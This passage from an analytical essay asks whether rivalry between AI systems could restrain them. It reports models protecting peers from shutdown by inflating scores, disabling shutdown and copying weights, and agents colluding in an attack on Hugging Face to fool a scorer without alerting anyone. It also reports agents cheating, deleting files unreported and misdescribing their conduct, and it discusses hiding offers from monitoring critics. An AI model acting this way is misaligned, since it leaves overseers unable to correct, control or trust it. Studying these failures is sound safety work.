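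Copies of one model can collude more easily. If a system knows that the other party is an exact copy facing the same decision, it can expect the copy to make the same choice. It can then stay silent and expect the copy to do the same, without the two communicating. Some people extend this argument to rivals, arguing that better reasoners make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes and so think more alike.

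I don't think similar reasoning is enough, however, because two excellent reasoners with different goals and information can still make different decisions.

An AI system that predicts its rival will stay silent can still gain by reporting the rival, unless the two systems' choices are correlated. Copies of the same system meet this condition, but it is doubtful that systems trained by different companies on different tasks do.

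The systems could also build a successor together. They would agree how much weight to give each one's goals, design a new system that pursues the mixture, check that it does, and hand over everything they control. Afterwards neither would need to trust the other, because neither would have any power left to cheat with. But to check the successor, they would have to solve the alignment problem, which people had hoped to avoid by relying on rivalry. Each would also have a reason to rig the design in its own favour. Systems of roughly human ability seem unlikely to manage to build such a successor, so rivalry could work for a while, though nobody knows how long.

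Other writers on AI safety think collusion needs none of this. Powerful parties that hate each other often still cooperate against weaker ones, simply because they talk to each other more. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler taking part.

The same could happen at the company. The committee meets once a month and offers the auditor 12 units of computing power for a report. Before the next meeting, the auditor and the payment system exchange thousands of messages. The auditor mentions the offer to get better terms, and the payment system raises its own offer to 15. The committee finds out too late to respond, so its offer has only improved the auditor's bargaining position. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic,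 who similarly fears that AI systems coordinate better than people and move much faster.

This is the most plausible of the collusion arguments, because it needs only fast communication and a common interest. But it doesn't show that the weaker party always loses. Siam, for example, stayed independent between the British and French empires, partly because it was useful to both as a buffer, though it lost territory to them. The argument also assumes that the powerful parties can talk freely, and people may be able to prevent that.

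### Drexler's conditions

Drexler thinks engineers can readily prevent collusion by choosing how AI systems work together. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. His 2019 report on AI services gave five features that make collusion difficult, and the later version on AI Prospects adds a sixth, sparse communication. The features suit services that answer questions, and they are harder to arrange among lasting rivals:

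| Feature | How it hinders collusion | Among rival companies' systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several different systems propose answers | A deal has to include more parties | Only a few developers are near the frontier |
| Several different critics check the answers | One honest critic can expose a deal | Possible, if the critics have access and someone listens |
| Proposers and critics have opposed objectives | Each can gain when another fails | Likely, except where all of them want less human control |
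| Systems have few channels of communication | They can't easily negotiate | Hard to ensure if they use the internet |
| Systems carry no memory from task to task | They can't reward silence later | Unlikely, since lasting rivals remember past dealings |
| Each system knows only what its task requires | It can't tell who else is involved or what is at stake | Unlikely, since guarding against a takeover requires wide knowledge |

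Having several critics helps most when a deal needs all of them to keep quiet. If ten critics each have only a 20% chance of exposing a bad plan, and they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. So Drexler doesn't need any critic to be very trustworthy. Lack of memory also helps, because an auditor that forgets each case can't be swayed by months of future payments, so silence is worth at most the one unit it receives now.

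But a very capable system might hide an offer to the critics in a plan they review, where people wouldn't notice it. Removing memory also doesn't stop copies of one model from making the same choice every time. Drexler's answer to both problems is to use critics that differ from one another, because a hidden offer has to persuade all of them, and they are less likely to make the same choice. His design therefore depends on the critics being really different.

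Drexler's argument also supports Madisonian rivalry less than it first seems to. He lists conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of parties, free communication, repeated dealings in which the parties can see each other's actions, and common knowledge that these conditions hold. A contest between three or four permanent AI rivals would probably meet all of them. The rivals' opposed goals would make collusion harder, but cartel members manage to collude despite having opposed goals.

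Even for services, the precautions may work only temporarily. The 50% chance mentioned earlier, that they would last long enough for people to find something more stable, is one blogger's judgement and doesn't come from a model. It applies to Drexler's services, so the odds are presumably lower for rivals that remember and talk freely.

### Models that protect other models

The collusion described so far is a bargain in which each side gets something. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues found that a model may protect another without any bargain. They tested eight models from six developers. Five were American: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other three, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, came from separate Chinese developers.

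The researchers gave each model a job that could lead to another AI's shutdown, such as grading its work. They told the model about its past dealings with this "peer", but never asked it to protect the peer. All eight models protected the peer at least sometimes. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes how models raised a peer's score to keep it above the shutdown threshold, changed settings to disable the shutdown mechanism, and copied the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server. Some graded dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching.

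The models protected even peers that they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more, at a rate that reached 99% in the most extreme case. A history of conflict therefore seems to weaken the tendency to protect peers without removing it.

Whether the peer came from another company matters a great deal for predicting how rivals would behave. Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances* quotes an example in which Gemini 3 refused to delete a system called "Gemini Agent 2", whose name suggests it was another Gemini model. A Gemini model that protects another Gemini model might still report a Claude model. None of the peers described was competing with the model for resources, customers or control.

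*I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026), a Duke University post about the study, gives two possible explanations for this behavior. Models may have absorbed loyalty from human writing, or their safety training may have taught them to avoid harm so broadly that they treat deleting a working AI as harmful. Either explanation would apply to models from many developers, because they all learn from human writing and most receive safety training, so opposed commercial interests wouldn't necessarily remove the tendency.

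*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive stages of training after it had learned from example conversations. The strength of its peer-preservation stayed almost constant, but the form of its misbehaviour changed. So the later stages didn't create the tendency in this model. It may have come from the first stage or the original human writing, but the result doesn't show which. The result does suggest that developers who train away one form of protection, such as inflated scores, should check whether another has replaced it.

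### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating against their instructions began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant them to work separately. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and some found a way to leave each other messages while looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three work for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI.

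About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of them were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than looking for the answers to their tasks.

The agents had little trouble recognising a violation. They often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack.

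Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did so. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others noted that they had no user to tell and didn't look for another way to report. Some posted their concerns on the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

The lack of a user was a poor excuse. As Cotra points out in her interview, the agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email. One agent considered emailing a researcher, but only to ask for access to private data. It asked the board for permission, another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. So these agents could restrain each other, but they did it on behalf of the group.

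If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Almost all of them must therefore have had far less than a 1% chance of reporting, at least in this situation.

The agents didn't always get along. One told the others to leave a shared piece of work alone, then found that somebody had changed it. Another announced a risky plan, gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Some pressured reluctant agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing the test. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically.

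The agents settled these quarrels among themselves and developed better rules for working together as a result. A defender of rivalry might expect such quarrels to lead some agents to inform on the others, but none led any agent to turn to people.

But these agents weren't rivals in the sense the Madisonian proposal requires. About 95% of them ran on one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They often understood very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. They also had little reason to compete, because one agent's success didn't hurt the others. According to Cotra, OpenAI reported that it had trained its agents to collaborate using an approved tool, and that its training may also have rewarded unapproved message boards.

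The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on many copies of one model to watch each other, even if each copy has its own task and the developer tries to keep them apart. It is only weak evidence about competing systems from different companies. Cotra notes that developers can train AI systems to compete, as they have long done with game-playing programs. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour may not be limited to OpenAI.

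The investigation had the same weakness as the agents' supervision. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with a misleading description. An auditor can fail in this way without making any deal with the other system, just by finding its excuses convincing.

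### When AI systems do report each other

Other agents have reported misconduct when that was their job. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) describes an experiment called *The Sentinel's Dilemma*, in which an agent was told to spy on other agents, get information from them and report back. The agent discovered that the others were communicating through directory names, much as OpenAI's agents did, and reported them. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet noticed text planted to override its instructions and warned its user, though this sometimes kept it from finishing its task.

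These cases were easier than the one in July because the spy had an explicit assignment and nothing obvious to gain from silence, and Sonnet was reporting an attack on its own user. Still, they suggest that the agents on OpenAI's message board that said reporting wasn't their task might have reported if someone had assigned it to them. This supports giving the job to an auditor with clear duties, but it gives no particular reason to make the auditor ambitious.

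An agent also needs somewhere to send its report. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents' working environments should allow whistleblowing. The definition it uses requires disclosure to an outside body that could correct the problem. A message board read only by accomplices in the wrongdoing doesn't qualify, and neither does an unread inbox. The developer of the misbehaving system may not qualify either, if it would rather hide the misbehavior. But agents could reveal confidential information through an outside channel by mistake, and a dishonest rival could fill the channel with false accusations.

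Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews Cotra on the podcast, thinks the incident strengthens the case for many different models. He compares a group of agents built on one model to a single person, and suggests that a completely independent model would be more likely to tell someone.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose half of all models would report a conspiracy like this one and the other half never would. If all the agents are copies of a single model, there is a 50% chance that none of them reports it, however many copies there are. With one agent from each of five developers, the chance falls to about 3% if their dispositions are independent. But all eight models in the peer-preservation study, which came from six developers, protected their peers, so the dispositions of today's models may be much less independent than that.

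To test whether rivalry discourages collusion, researchers could put models from two developers in a situation where both gain by hiding a violation. They could then compare how often these mixed pairs report the violation with how often two copies of one model do. They could also vary whether reporting is part of the job and whether the models can talk first. If mixed pairs reported much more often, even after talking, that would be good evidence that rivalry helps. If they reported no more often than copies, using models from competing developers would add little protection against collusion.

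Cotra doubts that weaker open models could check the most advanced systems, because the weaker models would be too far behind to understand what those systems were doing. An effective auditor would therefore have to be both independent and nearly as capable as the system it audits, which in practice means a model from another leading developer. Such models exist, since the top American companies are close in capability. But to use one in July, OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read over a thousand of its agents' private transcripts, some details of which it considered too commercially sensitive to publish.

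## How much alignment each system would need

Even if a rival developer's auditor is capable, independent and free to read every transcript, people still depend on it to report what it finds. It might do so because it is honest, or only because it benefits from reporting. The Madisonian proposal is attractive mainly because it seems to work on self-interest alone. If it also needs honesty, rivalry can't replace alignment, although it might still increase the safety developers get from whatever alignment they achieve.

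### Who would act for people

Suppose ten AI systems watch each other, and one starts diverting money to buy computing power it isn't allowed to have. Whether any of the other nine reports it depends on what they are like.

One of the nine systems may be fully aligned, which is about what the thought experiment with a one-in-ten chance would predict. That system would warn people without needing a reward, because it wants what they want. But people don't know which system it is, and the other eight can also raise alarms when an accusation would hurt a competitor. If each of the eight independently makes a false accusation in 10% of months, people will hear at least one in 57% of months. An accusation alone is therefore weak evidence, and a lone aligned system helps people only if they can check what it says.

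*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how much depends on that checking. When 15 models answered the same legal questions, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a lawyer with the statute book could have picked out correct answers that the vote rejected. These models differed in knowledge rather than alignment, but a lone aligned system would be in much the same position as a model that was alone in getting the law right.

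Alternatively, all nine systems might be partly aligned. Each would have some dependable good habits, such as not lying to its overseers, but also some gaps. No single system would then be people's advocate. In each situation, people would rely on whichever systems had no relevant gap, so it would matter a great deal whether the systems had different gaps.

If none of the nine systems is aligned at all, each will warn people only when the warning serves its own goals. A system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips gains by exposing one that wants to fill it with pencils, and people can also reward systems for warnings. But this protection lasts only as long as the systems gain more from warning people than from staying silent.

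### Honest answers from systems nobody trusts

Drexler argues on AI Prospects that a group of AI systems can be trustworthy even if people trust none of its members. He is writing about systems that answer questions, and he assumes that any of them might lie. But he also expects the group to reduce risk by "leveraging imperfect alignment achieved at the level of individual systems", so his argument still requires some alignment in the members.

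A system is untrusted if nobody has verified its alignment, but it may still be fairly honest. A good arrangement of such systems could produce reliable answers even if the systems aren't always honest. It is much less clear what an arrangement could do with systems that have no honesty at all. Drexler denies that safety has to wait for a breakthrough in alignment, but he still calls further progress on it extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned AI is more useful.

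Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a similar hope, which he calls "AI checks and balances", in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022). He borrows an analogy from Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but some candidates are schemers. The child can't judge a business plan, but might get the candidates to criticise each other, and would then only need to verify basic factual claims.

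Karnofsky also explains why a system with bad goals might tell the truth. A general-purpose AI with hidden aims that is looking for security flaws in software might keep quiet about them until it had collected enough to be useful. But if a developer trains a system only to find and patch flaws, revealing one earns it more reward than almost anything else it could do. If several such systems compete to find flaws the others missed, a system that saves a flaw for later risks losing the credit for it.

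That is a good reason to think people could get something useful from wholly misaligned systems. It works because anyone can confirm a security flaw by running the attack, but many of the things people most need to know can't be tested, such as whether an economic plan will leave people powerless in ten years. On questions like this, the child has to decide which adult is more believable, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the child could. So competition can extract checkable facts from systems with no loyalty to people, but for everything else people need some of the systems to be honest already.

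### Three checkers and a shared blind spot

Suppose three AI systems check a company's payments, and each misses 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Together they catch the other 99.2%, even though none is very reliable alone, which is the kind of result Drexler has in mind.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot that covers 10% of all violations. All three miss everything in the blind spot. Each also misses another 10% of violations, which is a ninth of the remaining 90%, and all three miss the same one of these (1/9)³, or about 0.14%, of the time. Together they miss

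10% + 90% × 0.14% ≈ 10.1%

of violations. That is more than twelve times as many as before, though each checker is exactly as accurate as it was. Adding seven more checkers with the same blind spot would still leave 10%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers. If they have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share of violations that both miss is

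*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Any two of the checkers with the shared blind spot both miss 11.1% of violations, a correlation of about 0.44 between their misses. That was enough to ruin the check, so mutual monitoring needs systems whose failures are much less than perfectly correlated. Its defenders sometimes say that anything short of perfect correlation is enough.

The same reasoning applies to the systems' goals. Suppose a huge number of AI systems have goals that approximate human values, each with its own random mistakes, and they settle every question by bargaining from equal strength. If one cares too little about privacy and another too much, their mistakes cancel out. With enough systems, the result would be close to what people want, even though no system is fully aligned.

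If a typical mistake in one system's goals has size 1 and the mistakes are independent, the average of 100 systems' goals is typically off by 1/√100 = 0.1. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 0.71, and adding more systems barely reduces this. If the mistakes are independent but one of the 100 systems holds half the power, the typical mistake is about 0.5 instead of 0.1, about the same as with four equally powerful systems.

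Rival systems will probably share mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing. They also rely on people to judge the models' answers, and Karnofsky notes that when people are confused about a question, they will reward an AI for getting it wrong. If the confusion is widespread, every developer teaches the same error. Developers also correct the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones nobody noticed.

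### How alike current models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

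In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. An AI auditor may therefore be lenient towards a system that makes similar mistakes, even without any deal between them.

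Newer models from rival companies are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. As the panel grows, this figure levels off near 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to models reasoning about short texts, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applies it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data for online shops.

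| Panel | Source | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 leading models from different companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same 6 plus 5 weaker open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 9 models | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 |
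| 21 combinations of model and prompt | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three models in the top row are about the closest thing to Madisonian rivals today, but together they count for less than one and a half independent judges. Human officials are probably more independent of each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

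Adding weaker models doubled the independent information because weak and strong models make different mistakes. But weak models also make more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models.

Choosing a checker from another model family doesn't necessarily help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity as well as their answers. With one method of reading that activity, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But cross-family pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

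Making the checkers somewhat better can help more than making them somewhat more independent. If two checkers each miss 20% of violations and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, the formula gives 9.8% as the share of violations that get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%, while leaving the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each checker's miss rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

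*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Song planted 150 errors across 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and another company's model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

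### Models differ more in how often they cheat

These studies measure mistakes rather than betrayals. Two systems could share a misconception about Colombian law but differ completely in whether they would help a rival steal.

There is some evidence that models' conduct varies far more than their mistakes do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

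Models from the same company can also differ a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. So developers' choices evidently have a large effect on how models behave, and current models are not all equally honest.

But these rates don't show whether the models cheat in the same scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Two checkers that each failed that often would fail together 0.17% of the time if their failures were independent and 4.1% of the time if their failures always coincided. Telling which is closer to the truth would require comparing the models scenario by scenario.

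Two checkers can't both fail more often than the better one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheating rates were also the rates at which models failed to report a violation. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would then both fail at most 0.8% of the time, however similar they were, and about 0.5% if they were independent. Nearly all of the safety would come from Astra. With differences this large, people would gain more by finding the most honest system than by giving it a dishonest rival.

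Even honest systems may start cheating when they see others cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone did so 94% of the time after they saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

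The effect also carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Vaid's agents were doing the same task as the cheaters, and an auditor with a different job might be less easily influenced. But an auditor has to look at other systems' misconduct, so it would be a problem if seeing misconduct were enough to spread it.

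### Whether the argument is circular

A critic can object that requiring the rivals to be partly aligned defeats the purpose of rivalry, which is to keep people safe when they can't verify that any AI system is aligned. People would still have to solve at least part of the alignment problem first.

Each system may only need to pass some threshold of alignment. If each had to be fully aligned, the objection would be decisive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of its conditions for control is that the goals of a system's parts are "sufficiently aligned" with its higher-level goals and with each other. People could then remain in control of what they care about even if the parts are imperfectly aligned, and without directing every AI system themselves.

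Extending the example of the three checkers shows where rivalry would help:

| Chance that each checker reports a violation | One checker misses | Three independent checkers all miss | All three miss if half of each one's misses are shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 28% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

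Three systems that almost never report violations are hardly better than one, because all three will usually stay silent. A single checker that reports 99% of violations is already quite good, though halving the remaining risk would be worthwhile if one miss could be catastrophic. Extra checkers catch the most additional violations when each system reports between about 20% and 80% of them. The proposal therefore depends on developers making considerable progress on alignment first, but it isn't circular, because checking helps most when the systems are only partly reliable.

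The last column, which assumes that half of the misses are shared, is probably more realistic than the one before it. Under that assumption, no number of checkers can reduce misses by more than half. This limit matters most if a misaligned system, or a series of them, can keep trying. If 0.8% of violations go unnoticed, it takes 87 attempts before at least one is more likely than not to have succeeded, compared with seven attempts if 10.1% go unnoticed.

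People would also have to know roughly which row they were in. They could plant violations and count how many each system reported, although a system that recognised the test might report honestly only during it. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake at least once. But if both say no to the first question and yes to the second, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

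The table represents alignment as a single number, the chance of honest reporting, which is probably the trait that matters most. A system indifferent to human happiness could still be an excellent checker if it reliably reported violations. A kinder system might be a worse checker, like the models that protected other models from shutdown. The checker must also accept correction, or people who rely on it to expose one uncontrollable system may end up with another.

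A system's honesty about itself matters less, which helps because current models aren't very good at it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in models' reasoning and actions during its tests. All five leading models in its hacking tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half of the time.

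Several systems can make up for that kind of dishonesty in a way that a single, equally honest system could not. If each one lies about its own conduct but tells the truth about the others, every violation still has a truthful witness. Current agents lean slightly this way, since those that Zhang and colleagues tested corrupted a deception detector's training data less often when the detector would monitor another system instead of them.

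But this benefit comes from the systems having separate interests, and it doesn't require any of them to seek power. Competition between developers also doesn't guarantee that their systems will have different blind spots, because developers who sell to the same customers and compare themselves on the same tests have good reason to copy whatever works. To make their systems' errors more independent, developers would probably have to deliberately use different training data and different human judges, even when this made their own models slightly worse.

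## Whether competition for people's work and trade would restrain AI systems

Checks between AI systems work best when the systems are already fairly honest. Another argument for rivalry applies even if they are dishonest, as long as they want something that people produce. Each system would then have a reason to keep people alive and working. A system with rivals would also have to treat people well enough that they didn't leave for a rival, much as employers have to when workers can find jobs elsewhere.

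### Taking less so that people stay

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) develops this argument in stages, with people in a weaker position at each one. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc, and people own the zinc.

At first, people can still punish the AI, for example with fines or limits on its electricity. The AI chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people choose whether to punish it. Stealing is best for the AI if it goes unpunished, but worse than buying if people punish it. If a theft costs people $10 million and punishing it costs them $2 million, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If punishment costs $20 million, people are better off putting up with the theft, so the AI steals.

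Thompson then makes the AI too strong for any government to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals. Each AI controls its own area and can't take anything from people in another AI's area. The AI can steal everything, or it can *skim*, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it steals everything, people permanently move some of their zinc production to a rival's area.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by stealing everything once, *T* what it gets by skimming in each round, and *s* the small amount it can take in each round after people have moved. The AI's discount factor is δ, which is close to 1 if it is patient. Skimming forever is worth *T* / (1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if

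δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets today by stealing, and the left-hand side reflects the future output it drives away. If *S* is 100 tonnes, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI skims when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. With a δ of 0.8, skimming is worth 200 tonnes and stealing is worth 140. With a δ of 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so the AI steals.

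Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AI systems compete by taking less from people. The model doesn't determine how far competition would lower what they take. Better terms for people would also give an AI less reason to keep to them. If rivals' offers meant that the AI could skim only 20 tonnes without people leaving, it would keep to that amount only if its δ were at least 80/90, or about 0.89. An AI with a δ of 0.8 would instead steal everything and let people go.

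### What rivals add to patience

People might be unable to leave because the AI systems collude or because one is far stronger than the rest. Even then, Thompson thinks a patient AI would tax people rather than rob them, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more.

The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that *s* is now what the AI can take from people who have stopped making an effort, rather than what remains after people have left. Much of the protection in the rival case therefore comes from the AI's patience, and people would have that protection without any rivals.

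Rivals help people most when an AI is impatient. An impatient AI with no rivals takes everything in every round, but if it has rivals, people lose everything only once and then move to an area where another AI takes less. Rivals may also limit how much a patient AI takes. Without them, it might be able to take 70 tonnes in each round instead of 40 before people stopped making an effort.

But having rivals can also make an AI less patient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to care a lot about the future because a digital system can survive on backups and has no natural lifespan. Future gains from its territory still count for less if a rival may soon take it over. An AI with a δ of 0.95 that has a one-in-three chance of losing its area before the next round should behave as if its δ were about 0.63, which is below the threshold in the first example, so it would rob people while it still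 could.

Developers also face a tradeoff over how patient to make AI systems, because short-sightedness seems to make a system safer while people are still in charge but more dangerous once they aren't. In Saklakov's model of shutdown, the patient system had the most to gain by escaping human control. But Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a way to make them less power-seeking, could make a powerful system more predatory.

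In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it gains nothing by preserving their future output. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only what they need to live on, which isn't worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose zinc from trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30. The AI will pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at 60% or more of what it would be worth immediately. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence level. Thompson borrows the idea from a study of how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

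In Thompson's view, the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly threaten to punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI cares too little about the future. Needing all three is only partly reassuring, because the conditions aren't independent. An AI that no government can punish can probably also stop people from leaving.

Some terrible outcomes would still count as avoiding catastrophe in Thompson's sense. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and points out that it would then give them food, healthcare and education if these made them more productive. By the same logic, the AI would have no reason to support anyone who will never produce anything for it.

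### From mutual attack to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also rely on self-interest, but they think the law has to change before self-interest can protect people. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is one of the two philosophers who wrote about the polarity problem. They focus mainly on misaligned AI of roughly human ability, which could do enormous harm but could also lose a war against people.

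Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If it pursues goals of its own, the developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the state would help. The AI therefore has good reason to act before they do. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Salib and Goldstein give these illustrative payoffs, with people's listed first:

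| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't change its decision, because it already expects to lose everything.

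Giving the AI a right not to be deleted might not help much either, because its owner could still make it work full-time on the owner's goals. Salib and Goldstein value that outcome at 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people, so the AI would rather obey than fight, which would get it only 1,000. But if people became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. This kind of right also benefits the AI only by making people worse off, so people would be tempted to revoke it.

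Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the same rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it, but ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals.

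In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than either could have gained by attacking at the start. Both sides therefore gain from respecting a right to trade, which is not true of a right not to be deleted.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only for very patient parties. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a δ of 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so attacking is better.

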